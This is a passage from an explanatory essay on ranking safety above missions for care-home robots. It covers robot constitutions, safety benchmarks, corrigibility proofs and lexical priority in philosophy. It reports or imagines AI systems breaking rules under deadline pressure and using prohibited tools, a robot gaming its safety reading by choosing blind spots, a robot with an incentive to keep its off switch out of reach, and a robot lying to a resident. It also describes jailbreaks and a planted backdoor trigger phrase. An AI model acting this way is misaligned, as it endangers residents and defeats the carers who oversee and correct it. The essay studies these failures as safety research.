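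Developers can make a model always take its highest-scoring output. This removes the rare accidents in the second and third rows, but it also makes the robot enter every time in the last row.

A judge model gives the constraints real precedence because its "no" stops an action however urgent the mission is. Its main weakness is wrong verdicts. Suppose the planner proposes an unpermitted entry on 10 trips in 1,000, and the judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable trips. Unpermitted entries then fall to one in every 2,000 trips, but the judge also blocks about 50 acceptable trips in every 1,000, or about five for each violation it stops. If the planner and judge run on the same underlying model, they may well misread the same situations, so the judge could miss far more than 5% of the planner's violations.

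A request with no harmful words can also lead a robot to make a dangerous movement. A robot told to "Bring Mrs Jones her tea" could scald her if its arm moves too fast. *From bits to atoms* points out that text-based guardrails do not check whether an action respects the limits of the hardware or the surroundings.

### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind used a written ranking on real robots in *AutoRT*, a system for collecting training data that Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues published in January 2024. A vision-language model described what a robot could see in an office building, a language model proposed tasks, and the system then filtered them. The prompts included a "robot constitution" that ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances and listed the robot's physical limits, such as having only one arm. Over seven months, the system ran up to 20 robots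 at once and gathered 77,000 trials.

The constitution opened with a reordered version of Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues ranked obedience to users last, below the robot's self-protection, because they thought people were more likely to ask for something that would damage the robots than the reverse. They also dropped the duty to prevent harm through inaction. As further safeguards, the robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a person with an off switch kept every active robot in view.

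People wrote the AutoRT rules by hand. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated constitutions automatically from real-world data. Their process also amends its own rules to add nuance. For instance, "Do not touch medicine" might become "Do not touch medicine unless a carer has asked for it".

The ASIMOV benchmark tests generated constitutions, which are written sets of rules for robots, using 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Image and text generators produced the situations from photographs of real scenes and hospitals' reports of injuries. The benchmark covers *semantic safety*, which depends on what things are and what people use them for, as well as where they are. With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules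 or no constitution.

A score of 84.3% means that roughly one answer in six is wrong. The benchmark concentrates on hazards, so a robot would make mistakes much less often on an ordinary day. A model with this score could be a helpful adviser, but it would be a poor choice as the only safeguard against injuries during a mission.

Constitutions seem to help most when somebody is trying to make the model misbehave. In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani asked models what a robot should do at turning points adapted from 824 works of science fiction. Adding a generated constitution raised agreement with human voters from 79.4% to 95.8%. Under a prompt designed to push the model towards bad decisions, it raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%. The constitution strongly influenced the answers under that prompt, but the remaining 7.7% shows that it did not guarantee agreement.

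### Safety tests for Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind has continued to build ASIMOV tests for its own robot models. Its Gemini Robotics 2 system, from July 2026, uses a reasoning model called ER 2 to talk to people, plan the steps and track progress, and a separate vision-language-action model to produce the motion. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this arrangement. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls involving the motion model, can predict that a task is impossible, and requests human help when it is uncertain.

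These are good things to measure because a planner that never asks will eventually guess wrong about something important. The robot with the cup of tea, for example, would often do best to ask a carer.

Parada calls ER 2 Google's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and in tests of human proximity. It is better than earlier versions at noticing people nearby, and it can stop the robot when someone gets too close, but to do so it must recognise the person and then call the stopping function. Google DeepMind states in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. A care home should therefore want a conventional safety filter beneath the language model that stops the robot whether or not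 the model calls the stopping function.

Version 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. On the same day, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of resistance to *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules. According to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026), Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model and a 96% success rate for a robot picking and packing parts in a Mercedes-Benz pilot.

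A resistance of 99.5% is high, and it suggests that the last row of the invented table above is too pessimistic for the best current models. The practical risk depends on how often people try. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 139 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A teenager visiting a grandparent might make that many attempts in an afternoon, although attempts by the same person would hardly be independent. Designers can make the robot lock after a few refusals, as phones do after several wrong passcodes.

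A robot needs more than jailbreak resistance to keep to its ranking. Most pressure on a care-home robot would come from people who want two reasonable things that conflict and aren't trying to trick it.

### RobotValues

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents RobotValues, a benchmark of such conflicts. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before anyone slips or try to comfort her, and neither choice is simply wrong.

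Han and colleagues did not film real homes, for reasons of privacy and scale. They generated the scenes in stages:

1. They drew a person from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, with details such as age, country, health and household size. They added one of ten rooms and one of five times of day.
2. A language model wrote a scene in which a household robot, partway through a chore, has to choose what to do next.
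3. The model proposed 17 possible actions, each based on a different value from earlier research on robots.
4. For every action, it wrote a first-person reaction from each person affected. Another prompt then worked out from these reactions which value the action put first.
5. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

Automatic checks removed weak material at every stage, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours reviewing the remaining pictures. Of 16,000 planned scenes, 8,707 remained, with about seven actions each. For the main tests, Han and colleagues sorted the actions under ten norms: safety, consideration for feelings, privacy, security of information, efficiency, obeying social rules, obeying the owner's commands, accommodating people's behaviour, honesty, and loyalty to the owner's interests.

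Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that roboticists commonly use, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2 and InternVL. Most have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They left out closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, as well as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which was too expensive and slow to test on so many images.

The models first chose the action they rated most appropriate in each scene, repeating the choice five times with the options in a different order. Safety and accommodation consistently ranked near the top. Privacy and security of information ranked low in several models.

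At first sight this is encouraging for anyone who wants safety to come first, but there are two problems with reading it that way. The checks had already removed any action that ignored a major safety issue, so the models never had the chance to do something reckless. And the scores describe a tendency. Han and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which a value with worth *w*ᵢ beats one with worth *w*ⱼ with probability

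*w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

If safety had nine times the weight of privacy, it would come first in 90% of comparisons between the two. A strict ranking would require it to come first in all of them.

The low score for privacy is a more practical worry, because a care home that bought a robot run by one of these models would get a ranking that nobody there had chosen, with privacy near the bottom.

The obvious remedy is to instruct the model otherwise. Han and colleagues told each model which value to put first, and counted how often it then picked an action that did so. The results for four of the models, and for choosing at random, were:

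| Model | Instruction agrees with the model's default | Instruction conflicts with it | Conflicts, but names a specific value |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% | 31.2% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Random choice | about 35% | about 20% | – |

When the instruction went against a model's default, the models chose wrongly about 80% of the time on average, and six of the ten did worse than random choice. The instruction had some effect, since a model that always repeated its default would have scored zero in the middle column. But a designer who tried to override the default by writing "put privacy first" at the top of the prompt would mostly have got the default ranking anyway.

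Even in the first column, where the instruction and the default agreed, the ten models chose wrongly between a fifth and a third of the time, which is a poor result for a top-ranked need.

More specific wording helped every model. The instruction in the last column named a value drawn from the scene, along the lines of "gentle deference to support elderly independence", instead of a broad norm. This favours detailed rules, but the improvement was modest, and a designer can't write a separate instruction for every scene in advance.

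Han and colleagues asked the models directly which action served which value, to test whether misunderstanding explained the failures. Models followed the instruction more often when they correctly identified an action's value, but still only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time in the conflicting cases. Most of the failures therefore came from how the models chose between actions, so clearer definitions alone would not fix the problem.

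Training worked much better than prompting. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 70% of the scenes, each with a stated value to put first, and tested it on scenes left out of training. Its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18.0% to 77.8%. The training also helped somewhat on a separate test about written advice, where accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.5%.

The training, though, produced a model that follows whichever value the prompt puts first. This is useful when the designer writes the prompt, but if users can write in it too, they can more easily get the model to put efficiency before safety. A designer who ranks safety first would want prompts to steer the model easily on the lower values but not on safety, and this training did not treat them differently.

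RobotValues shows how models handle an instruction, but not what residents would want, because language models wrote the scenes, the options and the reactions. It is also a multiple-choice test in which no robot acted. Larger models would probably do better. But roboticists use the tested models, and the task was about as easy as ranking values can get, since the options were written out and the top value was named.

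### When the plan and the movement disagree

A robot that picks the right option still has to carry it out correctly. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways a robot's behaviour can depart from what people want. Sometimes the plan itself is bad, as when a robot plans to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Sometimes the plan is fine but the movement is not, as when a robot sets out to pick up a bag of chips and crushes them. A robot can also produce a sensible-sounding plan and then do something that contradicts it.

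Such mismatches are possible because one model usually writes the steps in words and another turns them into motion. Sinha and colleagues warn that differences in timing, or in how the two models represent the scene, can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. For example, the planner might write "hand Mr Lee his tea, keeping the cup away from his lap". If the motion model learned from recordings of people passing cups across a table, it may follow the first half of the instruction and ignore the second, and a judge that reads only the plan will still approve it.

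This limits what written reasoning can prove. A robot that writes "the resident has not given permission, so I will wait" may not be respecting privacy, because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a robot can do the right thing for the wrong reasons. It might wait outside only because the door is shut, and walk in the next time a resident leaves it ajar. An alarming plan in the log is still a good reason to stop the robot, but a reassuring plan is weaker evidence, so a designer should test the robot's movements separately, with doors both open and shut.

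The paper is an argument about risks and does not measure how often they occur. The closest thing to a measurement is the RobotValues result, in which models that could name the value behind an action usually failed to use that value to choose actions.

Sinha and colleagues also describe ways an attacker could get around written rules. Robot models often start from language models trained on internet text, and an attacker could plant a phrase in that text, such as "for testing only", that switches off safe behaviour whenever it appears in an instruction. An attacker could also edit a warning sign out of the camera images, so that the robot follows its rules but applies them to a false view of the room.

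### Rules under performance pressure

A nursing home might tell its robot to complete 95% of deliveries within three minutes. The best evidence on how such a target affects compliance with written constraints comes from studies of software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. None of these agents controlled a robot.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li and colleagues, December 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent has a job of several steps and a performance target. Each scenario has two versions. In one, the instructions explicitly require the result. In the other, nobody asks for misconduct, but the easiest way for the agent to hit its target is to break an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Comparing the two versions helps to distinguish obedience from rule-breaking that the agent chooses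 by itself.

Across 12 models, the rate of violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the models fell between 30% and 50%. More capable models did not reliably commit fewer violations. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models in the study, had the highest rate. When the researchers later asked the models to assess their own actions, the models often classed them as unethical. As in RobotValues, but with more at stake, a model can apply a rule correctly when judging an action and still break it when acting.

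*PropensityBench* (Sehwag and colleagues, November 2025) put agents under gradually increasing pressure, such as deadlines and financial losses. The agents could finish a task with a safe tool or with one that their instructions prohibited. On average, they used the prohibited tool in about 19% of scenarios without pressure and about 47% with it. They used prohibited tools even more often when the tools had harmless-sounding names.

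Both studies are about a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the exact rates are out of date. The finding that models differ widely will probably last longer. Rates as far apart as 1.3% and 71.4% show that a model can follow a written rule under pressure, but that buyers cannot assume it will.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to robots. The planner in a system like Gemini Robotics 2 is a language model that calls a motion model as a tool, which is very close to what the software agents did. But a robot works in front of people who can object. A safety filter can also physically prevent some violations, though few filters would detect that a robot had skipped knocking on the door to meet its delivery target.

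A simple precaution is to put the three-minute target only in the planner's prompt and have a separate judge check the proposed action against the rules. The judge then has no target to meet by bending a rule. It can still make mistakes, but a tighter deadline will not directly make them more frequent.

### What written rules are good at

Despite these weaknesses, designers write rankings in words mainly because the alternatives leave so much out. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leaves a blanket on a space heater, or mixes bleach with ammonia because somebody asked for a clean kitchen. Jindal and colleagues add a hot cup of coffee handed to a child. A designer who thought of any one of these hazards could write a formula for it, but nobody could list them all, and Sinha and colleagues consider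 the attempt infeasible.

A language model has learned much of this knowledge from ordinary text, so the single line "do not injure anyone" can cover a hazard the designer never thought about, such as a blueberry. Most language models also know enough about manners to recognise, if asked, that a robot shouldn't discuss a diagnosis in the hallway. For these needs, the realistic alternative to a rule that usually works is no rule.

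This suggests splitting the top-ranked needs among the methods according to what each can do. Limits on speed, force and distance belong in a filter that does not depend on a language model. Needs that depend on meaning can go into the text, with a judge to enforce them and training on the cases where the model's default order differs from the home's preferred order. The home would have to find those cases by testing, since reading the rules would not reveal them.

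People who are not engineers can also read a written ranking and object to it. A residents' committee could notice that rule 2 covers bedrooms but not bathrooms, and the home could correct the text the same day. Automatically generated constitutions need this review more than hand-written ones do. A hospital's injury reports record burns, falls and poisonings, but they don't record that a robot got the woman to go to lunch by falsely telling her that her daughter was waiting. A constitution built from those reports may well have no rule against lying.

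## When the robot satisfies the measure and not the value

A safety need can outrank every mission and still fail to protect people. A robot cannot rank safety itself, so designers give it a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value they care about. For the tea robot, this might be the estimated chance of scalding someone in the next minute. Rank determines how much the proxy counts but doesn't make it accurate. The next three robots are invented, and each goes wrong even though its ranking works as intended.

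### A reading of zero beside a person

A robot carries tea through a dining room and estimates the risk of scalding someone from a camera at chest height. A resident kneels in front of it to pick up a spoon, below the camera's view. The software detects nobody, so the drive to avoid scalding is zero, and the robot swings round with the hot cup. The safety gate worked as designed, because it lets the mission go ahead when the need measures as satisfied. A larger penalty for scalding would not have helped, because it would have been multiplied by a drive of zero.

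If the robot passes people 200 times a day and its detector misses 2% of them, it passes four people a day while its safety drive is at zero. A second sensor that also misses 2% would cut this to one person every 12 or 13 days if the two sensors fail independently. Often they won't, because both may miss a kneeling resident who is below their field of view. Designers can also make the drive rise whenever the robot cannot see part of the space it is about to enter, so that an empty space and an unseen one give different readings.

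Testing the drive function repeatedly might not reveal the problem. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggested looking for drive functions that vary between runs, but a function that ignores kneeling people would do so in every run.

Animals make similar mistakes. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) models how bodily needs shape what animals learn. The model computes the reward for food from its taste and smell, before digestion, so it explains why animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward keeps the body stable, but only if the estimate from taste is unbiased. A robot's safety drive depends on its detector in the same way.

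### Learning to keep the reading low

The kneeling resident was bad luck, but a learning robot can also come to prefer its own blind spots. Suppose it can deliver tea by a bright main corridor or a dim back corridor:

| Route | True chance of a scald | People the detector sees | Risk the robot reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 0.2% | nearly all | 0.2% |
| Back corridor | 1% | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |

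A robot that strictly minimises its reading takes the back corridor, which is five times as dangerous. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls this specification gaming, in which an agent optimises an explicit metric while violating the spirit of the task. Training reinforces whichever routes produce low readings, so the robot can learn this without any concept of cheating. It might equally learn to point its camera at the wall.

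Strict ranking can make this worse. With a weighted sum, the robot might still use the main corridor if it was a minute quicker. If the ranking is strict and allows no slack, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in a faulty reading is enough to send the robot down the back corridor, however inconvenient that is.

Tests of the detector also become misleading, because a 2% miss rate measured on ordinary routes is a poor estimate for a robot that has learned to travel where misses are common. The designer should therefore measure the rate again after training, on the routes the robot actually takes. Ceiling cameras and staff accident reports would help, as long as the designer keeps them out of the reward, since the robot might otherwise learn to avoid the cameras too.

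### A safety need without a limit

Even an accurate proxy can cause harm if the robot never stops trying to improve its score. Suppose a robot's top need is to minimise residents' falls. Mrs Jones has a 0.05% chance of falling if she walks to the garden and a 0.01% chance if she stays in her chair, so the robot parks across her doorway whenever she gets up. Its estimates are correct and she does fall less often, but it has confined her to her room.

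How the robot goes wrong depends on which harms the need covers. If it covers only harm that the robot itself causes, the safest policy is to refuse all work, like the tea robot that waits forever. If it also covers harm that the robot could prevent, as Asimov's first law does, refusing work is not enough, and the robot has a reason to control people. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes the general point that an AI system that cannot balance its narrow goal with others can be harmful even when that goal perfectly matches a human objective.

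When a need is ranked first, no other need can limit it. By contrast, an excessive mission, such as delivering tea every five minutes, would at least be limited by the needs ranked above it. Under a weighted sum with a penalty of 10,000 points for a fall, the garden walk's extra risk of 0.04 percentage points subtracts 4 points, so the robot lets Mrs Jones go if the walk is worth 10 points to her. Under a strict ranking, no amount of lost freedom can outweigh that extra risk.

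The same problem may arise when a carer tries to switch the robot off. A robot that is off cannot prevent falls, so a robot that minimises falls has a reason to keep its switch out of reach.

### Needs that can be satisfied

One response is to give each need a target, so that the robot stops pursuing the need once it reaches the target. Bodies regulate themselves this way, which biologists call *homeostasis*. A thirsty person drinks a glass or two of water and then stops, because too much water is also harmful.

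Keramati and Gutkin give a formula for it. If *h*ᵢ is the current level of quantity *i* and *h*ᵢ* is its target, or setpoint, the drive is

*D* = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*),

where *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows with the distance from the target. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) uses the same reward, multiplied by a constant, for artificial learning agents.

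Suppose a robot looks in on each resident at night, and the home considers four checks ideal. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for this single need is the square of the distance from four. An unbounded objective that pays 4 points per check gives the same total after four checks, but the two then diverge:

| Check | Unbounded reward | Homeostatic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 16 − 9 = 7 |
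| 2nd | 4 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4th | 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 5th | 4 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 10th | 4 | 25 − 36 = −11 |
| Total after 10 | 40 | −20 |

The robot with the unbounded objective would keep opening the door all night, whereas the homeostatic robot stops after four checks and can then do something else.

The robot also has to discount future rewards. Keramati and Gutkin show that without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last levels of the drive. A robot could let the drive rise from 0 to 16 in the evening, losing 16 points, and regain them all by bringing the drive back to 0 just before the morning inspection. If each hour's delay reduces a reward by 10%, a recovery five hours later regains only about 9.4 points, so the neglect leaves the robot with a net loss.

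The formula suits night checks better than it suits injuries. With a target of zero risk, the drive would never reach zero and the robot would go on blocking the doorway. A target of 0.05% would let Mrs Jones walk to the garden, but the formula also counts risk below the target as a deviation, so a robot that found her sitting safely at 0.01% would earn a reward for raising her risk toward the target. For harms, the designer needs a one-sided drive that counts only risk above the target, as the excess risk in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks does.

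Alternatively, the designer can give the robot a second need that confinement would violate, such as time spent outside the bedroom. This need has to share the top level with safety, since a lower-ranked need would have no effect. Suppose Mrs Jones's fall risk is 1 unit above its target and her time outside is 3 units below its target. The combined drive is √(1⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.06. Eliminating the excess fall risk would reduce the drive only to 9, while one more unit of time outside would reduce it to about 4.12, so the robot moves out of the doorway.

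The drawback of this protection is that a neglected need can suppress the robot's response to a moderate danger. Correcting the fall risk earns 1 point when Mrs Jones has had enough time outside, but only 0.06 when she is badly short of it. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because in animals a strong need suppresses others, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. In a robot, needs should share a level only if the designer is willing to trade them against each other.

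### Whether agents respect a target

Writing a bounded need is easier than getting a learning agent to follow it. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested agents on small grids where they could eat, drink and run into hazards. In the simplest task, more food was always better. In the homeostatic tasks, the agent lost points whenever its food or drink level was too low or too high.

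The agents included DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network. Pihlakas trained it from scratch 100 times per task, for about a million steps each time. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, had one practice episode and one test. Random moves served as a rough lower benchmark and hand-written rules as a rough upper one. The table gives average scores on layouts the agents had not practised on, with a range for DQN because Pihlakas tried three network designs.

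| Task | Random moves | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.9 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat, avoiding dangerous squares | −1.15 | 19.5 to 19.8 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Eat, avoiding moving predators | −3.81 | 19.0 to 19.2 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −91.6 to −90.7 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −184.4 to −182.1 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

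DQN learned to find food and to avoid both kinds of danger, but when there was a target for food, it did no better than random moves. The study's two other learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, also failed at this. The hand-written rules show that the task is possible. When Pihlakas tested the agents on the same layout they had trained on, the best DQN version improved to −72.9, still a very poor score.

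The averages combine the penalties for eating too little and too much, so they do not show which mistake each agent made. An average can also easily hide rare failures, and Pihlakas reports that DQN sometimes did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. The agents might also have done better with more training. Still, the contrast between the first task and the fourth is a good reason to enforce a safety target with ordinary code where possible, instead of expecting a robot to learn it.

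*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models only numbers. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level that also drifted at random. The model lost points if the level was more than 10 away from the target of 100. It received the rules, its full history and a separate score for every objective. The researchers ran each task ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and ten times with GPT-4o mini.

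Both models largely succeeded when they had one level to maintain. With two independent levels, they often started well and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both under control for 41 steps, then let the second rise until it was 227 above target at step 100. In the worst published run, the model added steadily larger amounts and finished 10,978 above target. At step 99 of that run, it added 325 units, which gained it 325 points and lost it about 110,000.

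Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the models lost points by doing this, so it was not specification gaming. They suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximising when uncertain, or have learned this behaviour from training that adds rewards together. In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two objectives, and often put all ten into one. A hint about balance improved the results but did not eliminate the failures.

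The researchers published selected runs to illustrate the failures but no overall rates. Both models were small and are now old, and a current frontier model would probably do much better at such a simple task. However, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes *goal drift*, in which agents deviate from their original objectives during long tasks. The newest test from Three Laws, the research collective that published BioBlue, dates from July 2026 and concerns obedience, not bounded objectives.

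For a care home, the timing of the failures matters most. A robot that handled two needs correctly for 41 steps and then failed would pass a 40-step test, so designers should test for at least as long as a working shift. They could also clear the language model's record of its past actions between deliveries, which would give it less of a pattern to copy.

### Ranking human correction first

Targets help only if the designer has chosen them well. Alternatively, the designer can assume that some needs will be wrong and rank the robot's acceptance of correction, which researchers call *corrigibility*, above everything else. In 2015, Soares and colleagues listed five conditions for corrigibility: the agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from pressing the off switch, does not try to get the switch pressed, passes these properties on to any agents it creates, and otherwise does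 its job.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents an early safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proves that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile environments. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead builds corrigibility into a ranked list of values. It first proves that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive no further reward, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the genuine maximum. Some disasters also produce positive rewards. This is an extreme version of the dim corridor example, because here the agent can set its own reading.

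Nayebi replaces the single reward with five separate scores, called utility heads:

| Rank | Head | How it scores the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch will work |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells people is true, otherwise −1 |
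| 4 | Caution | a penalty for changing what remains possible afterwards, compared with doing nothing |
| 5 | Task | the value of the task to people, up to a fixed maximum |

Under this ranking, the robot would have to ask before blocking Mrs Jones's doorway, and a carer could refuse. It could not lie to the confused woman about her daughter to get her to come to lunch. But no head specifically covers injuries. They affect the task score, which ranks last, and caution also covers them if they are irreversible. Asimov put preventing harm above obedience, and Nayebi nearly reverses that order.

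### What Nayebi proves

Although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, it is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights and the task score runs from −*B* to *B*, the gaps must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅,

α₄ > 2*B*α₅/|*c*|,

where *c* works as the smallest caution penalty that the agent can incur. The last condition is the familiar rule that a weight must exceed the largest mission gain divided by the smallest difference in harm. With *B* = 1 and |*c*| = 0.1, weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 are enough. If an impatient user could raise *B* to 10, the fourth weight would have to exceed 200, and the task could outweigh caution. Because impacts can be arbitrarily small, Nayebi suggests rounding them or ignoring those below a threshold.

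Nayebi proves that, in a single decision, an agent with these weights always waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. It pursues the task only after meeting these conditions. The proof assumes that the agent calculates all five scores correctly and chooses the best option.

A second theorem allows for errors. The chance of a failure is at most

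*C* × (planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, *C* is about 0.53. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, even a robot that planned perfectly would need a scoring error of less than 0.005 points, on a scale that spans about 400. The error in question is also the largest in any situation, not the average. A robot that mistook one lie for a true statement would be wrong by 100 points, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

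Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk lies in how well the agent learns each score, so the ranking doesn't solve the problem of the kneeling resident. The design gives some protection against an agent that interferes with its own measurements. The caution score compares each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and Nayebi argues that it would penalize an agent for proposing a flawed sensor. In practice, separate monitors would have to estimate that comparison, and they would need to be accurate too.

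The theorem for agents that act repeatedly covers only agents that barely look ahead. It requires the margin that protects caution to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin is always smaller than α₄ and the sum is more than four times α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. An outcome two steps ahead then counts for less than an eightieth of an immediate one. Learning robots commonly use a γ of around 0.99, and a robot planning a route has to look further ahead than the theorem allows.

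Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm. He adds two assumptions to show that people benefit on average from a single decision. *Vigilance* means that the human switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutting down. A carer with 30 residents who taps "approve" without looking violates this assumption. *Caution*, here in a second sense, means that shutting down immediately does no harm on average. This is reasonable for a robot carrying a cup of tea but not for one lifting somebody out of the bath.

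The guarantee also depends on the agent waiting for approval before every action. A carer could approve each delivery as a whole, but would then have no say over how the robot behaves on the way. The paper contains no experiments, and the 2025 version lists the continuous actions of robots as unfinished work. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version, and its abstract says this does not reduce performance.

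If someone altered the robot's values, none of these guarantees would apply. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, although a program can feasibly check a limited number of steps. A household could therefore recheck its robot regularly, but could not certify that it would never misbehave.

Human approval is most useful as a veto. In Nayebi's set-up, the agent always stops when a person says "no", but it can proceed on a "yes" even if the person is mistaken. The July 2026 study from Three Laws reports that open-source language models administered the maximum electric shock in an obedience experiment modelled on Milgram's, so excessive obedience is a realistic concern. A designer could rank the veto highest and keep limits on speed and contact in a filter that approval cannot override. That would prevent a carer from authorising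 a collision, but not from approving the robot's request to keep Mrs Jones in her room.

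## Strict priority when every action carries risk

Under a strict ranking, the tea robot waits forever. Slack or a fixed threshold lets it move, but only by allowing it to accept some risk for the sake of a mission. Moral philosophers found the same problem in theories that rank certain duties above everything else, and they still disagree about whether such theories can accommodate risk.

### Two kinds of absolute rule

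Philosophers call a strict ranking *lexical priority*. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, credits the term to John Rawls, who ranked two principles for a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The first, which protects basic liberties, takes priority over the second, which governs social and economic inequality. *Rawls's Principles of Justice*, a handout from Pomona College, reproduces the rule: "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". Under it, a government could not accept a little censorship in return for higher incomes, but it could narrow one liberty to strengthen the whole system of shared liberties.

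Rawls recommended strict priority only for some pairs of values, warning that the lower principle never comes into play unless the higher one makes definite demands that people can meet. Protecting free speech is a demand a government can meet before it turns to incomes. But a robot told to minimise the chance of a scald could always reduce it further by going a little slower, so it would never get to its lower-ranked goals.

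Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as *side constraints*, which lecture notes from Pomona College explain as limits on action that forbid anyone to violate another person's rights. A side constraint differs from a top-ranked goal when breaking a rule once would prevent others from breaking it more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a constraint against killing, which forbids a person to kill even to prevent several other killings. In the care home, a robot whose top goal is to minimise falls has a reason to block Mrs Jones's doorway. A side constraint against confining people would forbid this, however many falls it might prevent.

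### The argument from risk

Both kinds of rule are easy to apply when the agent knows what each action will lead to. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) asked what an absolute prohibition requires of someone who isn't sure whether an action would break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to every theory with a lexical ranking. The question has three natural answers, and Huemer finds a problem with each.

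| Chance of a scald that rules out a delivery | What the tea robot does |
|---|---|
| Anything above zero | never moves |
| Only 100% | takes any route, if the tea is urgent enough |
| Anything above a threshold, such as 0.1% | takes route B and refuses route A |

A rule that forbids any action with a risk of harm would rule out every option in practice. Even waiting carries a small risk, since a resident might walk into a parked robot and spill the tea. Forbidding only actions that are certain to cause harm would make the prohibition pointless, because almost nothing is certain.

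Most engineers would choose the third answer. An obvious complaint is that the number is arbitrary, since no principle picks out 0.1% rather than 0.2%. Jackson and Smith's main objection is more serious. They imagine two skiers on separate slopes, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop either skier only by shooting him. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone unaware of the danger he is causing.

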